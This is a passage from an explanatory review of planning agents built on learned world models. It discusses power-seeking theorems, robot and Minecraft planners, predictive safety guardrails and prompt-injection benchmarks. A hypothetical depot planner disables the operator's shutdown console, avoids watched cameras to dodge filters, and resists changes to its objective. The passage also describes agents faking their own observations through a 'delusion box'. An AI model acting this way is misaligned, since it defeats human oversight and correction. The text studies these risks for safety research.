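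The theorem about shutdown covers agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. For other discount rates, Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal only if the larger set of possible futures contains a relabeled copy of the smaller one, a condition they admit few environments meet. They illustrate the shutdown result with the video game Pac-Man. If the rules of movement stay fixed, most scoring rules make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, because death leads to a single final screen, while survival leaves thousands of ways to continue.

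The proofs assume a finite world, full observation and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks rarely allow full observation and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, whereas the theorems count every rearrangement of a reward function equally. They conjecture, rather than prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

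*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the requirements of full observation and optimality and derives similar tendencies from retargetability. Roughly, a system is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its utility function, can redirect its choices towards different outcomes. Engineers can redirect a planner by rewriting its objective, which makes the design attractive but also brings it within the scope of this result.

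### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these results support fears of AI takeover. Power may help with many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he observes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which Thorstad argues is no evidence that an agent would try to take control of humanity in the first place.

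He also objects to counting states. In his example, the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it, so engineers could neutralize dangerous agents by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior.

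Thorstad adds that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with the two numbers swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. The same goes for an AI system that learned its values from reasonably good training.

Thorstad is right that a count of hypothetical reward functions cannot predict what a particular agent will do. The depot calculation does not use such a count, because the manager wrote the objective and anyone can work out which plan it favors. Splitting "off" into a thousand off states would change the count of rearrangements but not the comparison between 60 and 95 percent, since no parcels arrive in any of the off states.

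Thorstad's comparison with human scruples is less reassuring for a planner. He would not rob the bank because he has other values that count against it, but the depot's planner considers only the terms someone has written into its objective. Thorstad argues that language models understand morality well enough to recognize bad goals. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave moral reasons. But he accepts that serious errors are easy to foresee if people have to formalize an agent's goals and hard-code them in simple form, as they do when they give a planner a short written objective.

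He is also right about scale, since disabling a console is far from disempowering humanity. How far a planner goes depends on its objective, the actions open to it and the information in its model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a partial defense of instrumental convergence that takes this into account. It uses finite decision trees and allows any utility function over final outcomes, so its results don't depend on rewards adding up over time. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that you often can't tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goal. For example, ten more vans and three more hours would help the depot in different ways, and the better choice depends on the orders. Predictions are firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would serve almost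 any goal.

### Tools, agents and the person in between

An obvious precaution is to let the planner search but not act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that developers could build powerful AI as a tool, much like a navigation app that finds the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. Agents don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and they can learn more efficiently because choosing what to try, observe or compute next is a kind of action.

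In the depot, the tool version would show the manager its plan for approval. She could then stop a bad plan, but the planner would still rank plans the same way. If the model predicts that the operator might halt the deliveries partway, the best-scoring plan still includes the trip to bay 4, which looks to the manager like just another van going to charge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that instrumental goals could return when people ask even a non-agentic predictor for action plans. Selecting the plans most likely to succeed can resemble maximizing a reward, and when a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, this selection favors plans that exploit loopholes in those rules.

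Branwen's commercial argument has held up well. Tarsney describes how developers already turn language models into agents. A user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the results to the model. The depot has a similar reason to remove the manager's approval, because when a lorry blocks the slip road, every minute the new route waits on her screen delays the parcels further.

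### Capable agents and the models inside them

Developers could also skip the separate world model and train an agent directly by reward, but a broad class of capable agents would still have to learn how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent reliably reaches many different multi-step goals, one can recover an approximate model of its environment from its policy alone.

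Their agent receives a goal together with the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is $\delta$ if it achieves every goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment must be finite and fully observed, its probabilities must stay constant, the agent must have at least two actions, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the policy. For $n > 1$,

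$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When $P$ is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10 percent, the estimate is off by at most 7.5 percentage points for an agent that handles sequences of 101 subgoals, and by at most 2.4 points for one that handles sequences of 1,001.

In the recovery method, engineers give the agent either-or goals and observe which alternative it pursues. In the depot, they might ask it to send a van along the ring road ten times. Its first action would be a bet on whether the van will get through more than $r$ times or at most $r$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If it bets on "more than $r$" up to $r = 6$ and on "at most $r$" from $r = 7$, the chance of getting through is about 70 percent. Engineers repeat this for other actions and places to recover the probabilities that a planner would use.

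Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Still, the average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the method can work even when agents perform quite unevenly, at least in a small, fully observed world.

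The theorem that capable agents contain world models does not support the converse, that capable world models must contain agents. Engineers choose the goal as an input, and the method returns only transition probabilities, which do not rank outcomes. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to infer a goal, and Richens and colleagues use a policy and a goal to infer a model. They say their proof does not show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

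They suggest using recovered models to check the safety of agents trained without an explicit model, but the estimates can miss rare events. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting the console's power, the error bound for the agent with 101 subgoals is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. The recovered model could therefore put the chance at zero, and a safety check based on it would miss the danger.

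The theorem does not extend to myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their next action. For these, Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy gives no useful information about the transition probabilities. A myopic agent therefore does not need a world model, but it may still have one that cannot be inferred from its choices. For example, if engineers attach a one-step planner to a full world model, the model still includes bay 4. The planner has no reason to send a van there because the trip delivers nothing in the next step, but for the same reason it won't charge a van for a later delivery. It is also unclear how much an agent must learn when it sees only part of its environment, as the depot's agent does.

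### Reading, filtering and editing the search

One could reply, based on LeCun's case for control by design, that the instrumental goals now arise in an explicit search that engineers can read, filter and edit. Bay 4 is a good test of how much this helps.

An engineer reading the plan would see a van going to bay 4, which looks like any other charging trip. The reason for the trip is in the predicted latent states, which may be long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect many direct answers to remain uninterpretable, even from a system designed to explain itself in words. They compare such a system to a physicist who can judge how water will flow but cannot put the judgment into words. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but they would first need a reason to question that particular trip.

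A separate planner allows a test that is much harder to run on a trained policy. Engineers can set the predicted chance that the operator stops the agent to zero and run the search again. If the trip to bay 4 disappears from the plan, the planner had included it because of the switch. Engineers must first find where the model represents the operator stopping the agent, which still requires interpreting the model but is a smaller problem than explaining every number in every plan.

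Filtering helps with dangers that engineers have already identified. Suppose they reject every plan that cuts the console's power. The planner might then keep late vans away from the cameras that the operator watches, reducing the chance of a stop to 1 percent per step. This plan succeeds with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, still far better than 0.60. Each new filter removes the plans that engineers described, and the planner then finds the best of the rest. Training has a similar problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalizing visible power-seeking can inadvertently reward agents for seeking power where nobody is looking.

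Engineers can also edit the objective. If success is worth 1, a penalty of more than about 0.37 for disabling the console makes the planner leave the console alone. This is an advantage over a policy network before the agent starts work. But once the agent is running, if its model predicts that the manager will change the objective at noon, the planner scores that future by its current objective. Tarsney gives the example of an agent that maximizes paperclips and would prevent anyone from making it minimize them, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

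### How small risks add up

A guardrail that checks predicted harm does not have to recognize why the planner chose an action. But if it judges one action at a time, even a strict limit can permit a large total risk. Suppose it allows any action with up to a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious harm. If 1,000 actions each carry that risk and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is

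$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

If each action carries a 0.1 percent risk, the total risk after 100 actions is about 10 percent. To keep the total for 1,000 actions near 1 percent, the limit would have to be about 0.001 percent per action, and the predictor would need to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

The figure of 63 percent assumes that every action carries the maximum risk the guardrail allows. Most van movements in the depot would carry far less, and risks that share a cause can add up more slowly. If every action depended on the same faulty map, for example, the total might be little more than 0.1 percent. But a planner can raise the total risk, because where faster plans are riskier, it tends to choose actions just under the limit. It may also split a dangerous plan into actions that each pass the guardrail. Twenty independent actions with a 0.1 percent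 risk each have a combined risk of about 2 percent, and the guardrail would reject a single action with that much risk.

Designers could instead give the agent a risk budget for the whole deployment and subtract each action's predicted harm from it. This caps the total predicted harm, but the guardrail then has to predict how actions combine over a long period, which is harder than predicting over a short one. Eventually the agent uses up its budget and has to stop, even if the work is unfinished.

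### Bengio's route from predictor to agent

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe how one could turn their predictor into an agent. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, but if engineers included its previous outputs and new observations in each new question, the system could update its knowledge and pursue a task over time. They avoid this when they want a purely non-agentic system, but their longer-term plan includes agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio writes that he hopes to use the predictor as a foundation for safe agents that have no bad intentions in the first place.

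For an untrusted agent, the guardrail in the 2025 proposal checks each action against several plausible readings of the safety rules and blocks it if it is too likely to violate at least one of them. It also rejects requests that rest on contradictory or extremely improbable assumptions, because a predictor can give almost any answer about a situation that cannot occur. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues don't claim that these checks would guarantee safety around a powerful agent that hides its goals. They think stronger guarantees would require constraints on the agent's own design, and suggest turning a Scientist AI into an agent and keeping the guardrails around it as a starting point.

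To deal with instrumental goals in the plans themselves, they would also use counterfactual questions, which ask the predictor to assume that its output has no influence on the world. Designers could try something similar in the depot by having the planner evaluate plans as if the operator never stopped the agent. Every plan would then have zero chance of being stopped, so the trip to bay 4 would bring no benefit. But the planner would also have no reason to protect the switch. If bay 4 happened to have the fastest charger, the planner would still send a van there and accidentally cut the console's power. The guardrail would have to identify the loss of power as a problem.

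The paper also gives a detailed example of a predictor-based search for scientific experiments. A separate network proposes experiments, favoring those likely to settle which of several theories is true. People or simulations then carry them out, and the results are added to the data. The objective is to gain information, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues recognize that a plan could score well by tampering with the source of that information. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments, treating the AI's own computations as outside the imagined world, and checking each proposed experiment with the guardrail.

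They leave open whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent with assured safety, and they want to use the non-agentic predictor to help find out. One reason they give for building such an agent is that people might need it to defend against a dangerous one built by somebody else.

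## What planning agents with learned world models have achieved

The depot's planner found the detour to bay 4 because its model was accurate over ten steps and its search covered plans of that length. The learned world models that researchers have built are often wrong, and planners using them on real robots have mostly planned only a short way ahead.

### The sampling planner

Many of these planners search by sampling. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, controlled a robot arm with a common version of this search, the cross-entropy method. Each time the arm has to act, the planner goes through these steps:

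1. It draws several hundred random action sequences. Each number in an action, such as how far the hand moves to the left, comes from its own normal distribution.
2. The world model predicts the latent states that each sequence would lead to. Researchers call such a chain of predictions a rollout.
3. The objective scores the rollouts, and the planner keeps the best few sequences.
4. The planner computes the mean and variance of those sequences and draws a new batch from normal distributions with these values. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
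5. The arm carries out the first action of the final average sequence. The planner then looks at the new camera image and starts again.

Suppose the hand should move 10 cm to the left. The first batch of samples is spread around zero movement. The samples that end nearest the target mostly go left, so the second batch might center on 6 cm to the left. After a few more rounds, nearly all the samples are close to 10 cm to the left.

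The method works with any model that predicts the results of actions, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. With 10 possible moves per step, there are 10 one-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. A planner that samples 8,000 plans can cover all the one-step plans but fewer than one in a million of the ten-step plans.

### Robots that plan toward a photograph

Assran and colleagues trained their world model in two stages. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the latent states of hidden parts of the video rather than their pixels. The videos contain no record of actions, although many, such as YouTube tutorials, show people pursuing goals. The team then froze this network and trained a smaller one to predict how an arm's movements change the scene, using less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering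 a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failures, and the team left out labels for the task and whether it succeeded.

The objective is a photograph of the desired result. If $z_g$ is the latent state of the photograph and $\hat z_{t+H}$ the predicted latent state after $H$ actions, the planner minimizes

$$\left\|\hat z_{t+H}(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}) - z_g\right\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the two. For each action, it scored 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. When the team planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, a tenth as many samples took 4 minutes, and the arm never managed to pick up an object and put it down in the right place.

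The team tested the system on robot arms in two labs absent from the training recordings, with 10 trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate robot demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
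| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials the percentages are rough, but the advantage over Octo is large on most tasks that involve objects.

The planner looked only one action ahead, and each action moved the hand by at most about 13 cm. For picking and placing, people supplied the rest of the plan by giving the system photographs of the arm gripping the object, the object near its destination and the final position. They had it work towards these images for 4, 10 and 4 actions respectively. Like the one-step planner in the depot, which had no reason to visit bay 4, this system provides little evidence about instrumental goals in planners that look further ahead.

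The model infers from the camera image which way the arm's axes point, and the team had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. The model also misjudges distances. In one test, it gave the best score to a movement of about 5 cm when the right movement was about 10 cm. Replanning after the next image corrects this, but errors accumulate within a long rollout because it receives no new images.

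The successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), plans toward a single photograph of the final result. Its training data include 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 had. Human operators or previously trained policies produced these actions, so the data again come from people and agents with goals. Across models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, prediction error fell predictably as training compute increased. Larger models were also better at grasping, lifting and placing objects with a real arm. With models of at least 2 billion parameters, the planner kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, whereas with smaller models it often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

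In simulation, some object tasks need non-greedy plans, in which an early step does not bring the scene closer to the photograph. Only models trained with more than $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations solved these tasks. The trip to bay 4 is also a non-greedy plan. Engineers want larger models so that robots can find useful detours, but the same ability would let a planner find harmful ones.

Both systems predict a single future for each sequence of actions, but the planning rule at the start needs probabilities because it averages utility over the possible futures. A model trained to make one prediction with the smallest absolute error tends toward the median outcome, so a 10 percent chance of a traffic jam or a rare accident could disappear from the forecast. A probabilistic version of the architecture exists, but according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models,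 researchers have so far studied it only in theory and toy experiments.

Sampling also becomes harder as a body gets more joints. In *Lifting Ego World Models for Planning and Control*, Wang, Darrell and colleagues let the planner choose waypoints for a human-like body and trained a policy to turn them into joint movements. This reduced the error in joint positions by a factor of up to 4.7. Engineers can still read the waypoints, but the policy determines how the body moves between them.

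### Dreamer 4 and training in imagination

Engineers can also use a world model in place of the real environment when they train a policy by reinforcement learning. A learned reward model scores the imagined rollouts. The trained agent can then act without searching. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a policy can retain biases from its imagined experience even if it no longer uses the world model.

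In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used this method to train Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one. An earlier Dreamer agent learned by playing the game, without human data, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained agent found diamonds within 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 instead learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players.

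Training had three phases. The world model first learned to predict the next frames from the video and the players' actions. The same network then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict rewards, which the team derived from recorded events such as obtaining an item. Finally, the team froze the main network and improved the policy in imagined rollouts.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it found diamonds in 0.7 percent. The strongest comparison agent, an imitation policy built on the vision-language model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of its games. Training in imagination helped most with the hardest items to get.

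People chose the sequence of subtasks leading to the diamond and prompted the agent with them one at a time. The policy itself learned over a shorter time range, because training multiplied rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay. At 20 steps per second, a reward 12 seconds away counted about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counted less than 3 percent as much. The world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change. Even so, a person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier model.

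Training a world model on recordings of people pursuing goals can distort its predictions. When a person placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that nobody had built soon appeared. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion" and attribute it to a poor grasp of the game's mechanics. A model that had learned how players usually finish their buildings would also be expected to do this, because it would predict what a typical player does next instead of only the result of the action it received.

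Hafner and colleagues took two precautions relevant to this problem. They trained the predictions on randomly chosen clips, because clips chosen for their successes would make the predictions too optimistic. They also kept information about the current task out of the predictions, so the task could affect the imagined future only through the agent's actions. This puts the separation between knowledge and purpose into practice only partly, because the second phase trained the same network both to predict the world and to imitate the players.

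The team also tested how much the model could learn from video without recorded actions. With action records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its score on one measure of image accuracy improved 85 percent as much as it did with the full set of records. The model can therefore learn most of what it needs from video alone, at least when the video shows people playing the same game.

### How planners exploit errors in the model

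Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses a plan that scores well only because the world model predicts its outcome incorrectly. This can happen even when the objective is exactly right.

Suppose the depot's planner compares $N$ plans that would each deliver 90 parcels. The model's estimate for plan $i$ is

$$\hat U_i = 90 + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

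with independent errors. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the highest one, which is also the one with the largest positive error. That error averages about $3.2\sigma$ among 1,000 plans and $4.9\sigma$ among a million. If $\sigma$ is 2 parcels, the planner expects about 96.5 parcels from the best of 1,000 plans and 99.7 from the best of a million. It gets 90 in both cases.

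The depot loses no parcels here because all the plans are equally good, but it does lose parcels if the model predicts some plans less accurately than others. Suppose the model predicts exactly that a familiar plan will deliver 90 parcels. Unusual plans, along roads the vans have rarely used, would deliver 85, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. If the planner considers 10 unusual plans, there is a 6 percent chance that at least one looks better than the familiar plan. If it considers 1,000, the chance is 99.8 percent, so searching more plans makes the depot more likely to deliver 85 parcels instead of 90.

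Similar plans share errors, so 8,000 sampled plans for a robot's movement contain far fewer than 8,000 independent errors. The cross-entropy method also averages its best samples, which dilutes isolated errors. But if the model overestimates how well a whole group of similar plans would work, resampling concentrates the search on that group.

Planning can work even when the planner can exploit errors in its model. Zholus and colleagues found that a model's average prediction error correlated strongly with how well a robot planned with it, which would be surprising if the planners were mostly exploiting errors. However, their tasks were short, and failures such as dropping an object are easy to notice. Errors about harm are more worrying. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot whose internal state no longer includes a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner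 chooses it. A guardrail that relies on the same model would also approve the path.

Engineers have several remedies. One is to train an ensemble, a group of models that start from different weights or learn from different samples of the data, and have the planner average their predictions. With five models and independent errors, the standard deviation for the unusual plans falls from 2 parcels to 0.9, and the planner almost never prefers one of the 1,000 bad plans. But the models usually learn from the same records and so make some of the same mistakes. If all five share half of the error variance, the standard deviation falls only to 1.5, and the planner still picks a bad plan 46 percent of the time. An ensemble of five also needs about five times as much computation, which would increase V-JEPA 2's time per action from 16 seconds to about 80 unless engineers added hardware.

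An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of plans whose outcome the model can't predict well:

$$\text{score} = \hat U - \lambda u,$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO, which Wang and colleagues list among the defenses against model errors, applies such a penalty when training a policy in imagination. In the depot, with $u = 2$ and $\lambda = 2$, each unusual plan loses 4 points, and the chance that the planner picks one of the 1,000 bad ones falls from 99.8 percent to 0.3 percent. The price is that it also rejects good unfamiliar plans. An unusual plan that would deliver 93 parcels now loses to the familiar one about 7 times in 10. The penalty also depends on a good estimate of $u$. Engineers often use the disagreement within an ensemble, but this is small when all the models make the same mistake. If no van had ever charged at bay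 4 during the recordings, they might all agree that the console would keep its power.

Short rollouts end before prediction errors build up, but the planner then doesn't account for anything beyond the horizon. To address this, V-JEPA 2 uses photographs of intermediate goals supplied by people, and Dreamer 4 uses a network that estimates later rewards. The policy may then learn to exploit errors in that network's estimates instead of errors in the world model's predictions.

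Dreamer 4 also penalizes the policy for moving too far from the behavior it learned from players. This keeps the policy near situations that the recordings cover, but also discourages strategies that no player used. The training algorithm uses only whether an imagined rollout went better or worse than expected, not by how much, which limits the effect of a single prediction that is far too optimistic.

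### Language models as world models

Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and much of it describes actions and their consequences. As Zhu explains, training to predict the next word can therefore teach several kinds of prediction. In a given situation, a language model can describe the result of an action, as a world model does, or propose an action for a task, as a policy does. Because both abilities are stored in the same weights, using a language model as a world model does not separate knowledge from goals in the way LeCun and Bengio want, even if engineers only ask it for predictions.

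*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that plan this way. RAP uses a language model to predict the states that would follow different reasoning steps, then searches the resulting tree. WebDreamer and WMA predict what a web page will look like after one or a few clicks and use the predictions to filter out poor actions. WebEvolver also uses predicted pages to produce new training data.

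The benefits of world models vary. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, review earlier work in which agents rarely used a world model when they had the choice, or misread its predictions. Even when researchers forced the agents to simulate before acting, the results did not consistently improve. A sampling planner always uses its model because it ranks plans by the model's predictions, but it can therefore choose a plan that ranks highly only because those predictions are wrong.

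### Predicting consequences as a safety check

Chen and colleagues' SafePred uses a language model to predict the consequences of an agent's next action. In their example, an agent setting up a software project upgrades the computer's own version of Python. This solves the immediate problem but later breaks other programs that depend on the old version. A check based only on the current screen would probably allow the upgrade.

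SafePred's predictor receives the screen contents, the proposed action, recent steps, the current plan and a list of safety rules. It describes the next screen and, in general terms, how the action might affect the rest of the task. It does not predict later screens one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider such predictions unreliable. If the predictor predicts a serious enough rule violation, SafePred blocks the action, explains the risk and has the agent revise its plan.

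In SafePred's tests, the agent was GPT-4o and the main predictor was Qwen3-Max. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87 to 99 percent and the share it completed from 22 to 35 percent. On WASP, which tests whether instructions that an attacker has hidden in web pages can divert an agent, rule-following rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent and completion from 63.1 to 97.6 percent. A language model judged rule-following on both benchmarks.

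Much of the gain in rule-following does not require prediction. On WASP, showing the agent the safety rules raised its rule-following rate to 89.3 percent, and HarmonyGuard, which checks actions without predicting their later effects, reached 92.9 percent. SafePred's advantage over HarmonyGuard was larger in task completion, where SafePred scored 97.6 percent and HarmonyGuard 76.2 percent.

There is little evidence on delayed risks, which are the reason for predicting further ahead. The percentages reported for OS-Harm imply that 44 tasks have long-term risks and 56 have short-term ones. The agent followed the rules in 41 of the 44 long-term tasks without protection and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper gives the completion rate with SafePred on these 44 tasks as 35 percent, but this is inconsistent with its rates of 35 percent overall and 42.9 percent on short-term tasks. Those two rates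 imply that the agent completed 25 percent of the long-term tasks with SafePred, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 without protection.

Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on newer agents. The agents worked without a predictor, with one they could consult, or with a guard that checked their actions and blocked those with predicted violations. Merely offering the predictor helped little, and it lowered the safety score of two of the four agents on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office tasks with limits on access and information sharing. The agents consulted it in 25 to 47 percent of these tasks, and in at most 16 percent of the simulated household tasks in IS-Bench.

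The table compares agents without a predictor to agents with the blocking guard. Safety and completion on HarnessAudit are scores out of 100. Safe success on IS-Bench is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | HarnessAudit safety | HarnessAudit completion | IS-Bench safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
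| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The guard made all four agents safer on the office tasks, but only Gemini improved on the household tasks. The guard also increased the amount of text the models processed about sixfold on the office tasks and threefold on the household tasks.

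Zhao and colleagues then tested seven predictors on recorded runs. Several detected a much smaller share of risky actions when the risk lay further ahead, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy is a poor guide here because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never warns is 95 percent accurate.

They also corrupted the predictions in five ways, and some of the safety gains survived. This is weaker evidence against the usefulness of prediction than it seems, because four of the changes damaged or removed the explanation but kept the predictor's judgment of whether the action was risky, which the guard could still use to block actions. The fifth reversed that judgment, so the guard tended to block the actions it should have allowed. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score then rose to 90.1 while completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets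 very little done can evidently score well on safety, so a higher safety score alone does not show that the predictions were useful.

In another test, a sandbox replaced the learned predictor. Each proposed action was run in this separate copy of the environment, and the result was checked. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as the 85.1 it scored with the predictor. Better one-step forecasts therefore did not help this agent. Violations still occurred later in its runs, since an agent can get a safe result from one action and then do something unsafe with it.

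The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both found that blocking actions with predicted violations makes agents safer on digital tasks. SafePred's gains are larger partly because hidden instructions easily misled GPT-4o, an older agent, so there was more to correct. SafePred's predictor was also a newer model, whose advice might have helped even without forecasting, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly used the same model as agent and predictor. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a different predictor, the blocking guard still raised safety by 3 to 4 points and lowered completion by 1 to 3.

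Differences in the kind of risk probably explain why only SafePred greatly improved task completion. A hidden instruction on a web page pulls the agent away from the user's task, so blocking the action it calls for also returns the agent to that task. On HarnessAudit, the unsafe action, such as opening a file the agent has no permission to use, is often part of how the agent tries to do the task. If the guard blocks that action, the agent has to find another way to finish, which it sometimes fails to do.

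## Defining a utility over the states of a learned model

V-JEPA 2's planner tried to reach the state shown in a photograph, and Dreamer 4 learned its rewards from events that the game had recorded. The depot's manager wants customers to receive their parcels. No one can state that goal correctly until the planner can compute something that corresponds to it.

An observation-based utility scores what the sensors report, such as the "delivered" signal that a van sends when it scans a label. A utility over latent states scores the model's summary, such as its estimate of where each parcel is. A utility over world states would score where the parcels really are, but the planner can't compute that, because its only information about the world comes from its sensors and its model.

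Suppose the depot's cameras cover the yard but not the insides of apartment buildings. For 100 parcels, three plans have these expected results by 18:00:

| Plan | "Delivered" signals | Delivered according to the model | With customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand each parcel to its customer | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Scan and leave each parcel in the lobby | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| Scan every label in the yard | 100 | 0 | 0 |

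A planner that counts signals scans the labels in the yard, because that is quick and traffic can't delay it. A planner that counts deliveries in the latent state gains nothing by this, because the model still represents the parcels as being in the yard. But the model's observations don't distinguish a parcel in the lobby from one in the customer's hands, so this planner leaves the parcels in lobbies.

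### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined what extremely capable agents would do if their utilities were based on observations. They gave each agent a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. Scanning labels in the yard is a crude example. The box applies a function $d$ to every observation before the agent receives it, and the agent chooses $d$ as part of its action.

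Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects $\bar r$ on average without the box. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the agent can set its reward to 1 if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 on average will use the box by the time it is 67 percent sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.97 will use it by the time it is about 97 percent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

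Ring and Orseau find that agents with a goal defined on their observations also use the box. So do agents that score points for predicting their next observation, since they can program the box to produce a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. They argue for these results but don't fully prove them.

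They also consider agents whose code the environment can change. Once such an agent has fixed its reward at 1, only a change to its code can lower it. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to keep its code intact. An agent that fakes its success can therefore still have a reason to disable the operator's switch.

### Utility computed from the model

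Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from the model instead. The agent infers a model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations, then averages utility over the histories $z$ of internal states that the model considers possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

In one of his examples, the world has three yes-or-no variables. The agent sees two of them, can overwrite what it sees, and scores a point when it correctly guesses the third. The hidden variable always equals the previous value of one of the visible variables, so an agent that keeps watching always guesses correctly. That visible variable follows a fixed rule, except for a 1 percent chance of flipping at each step. If the agent overwrites its view of the variable for one step, its chance of guessing correctly falls to 99 percent, and the chance approaches 50 percent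 the longer it does this. Faking observations earns no points, so the agent doesn't do it.

Hibbard shows this only for examples. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates why the model has to be accurate with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

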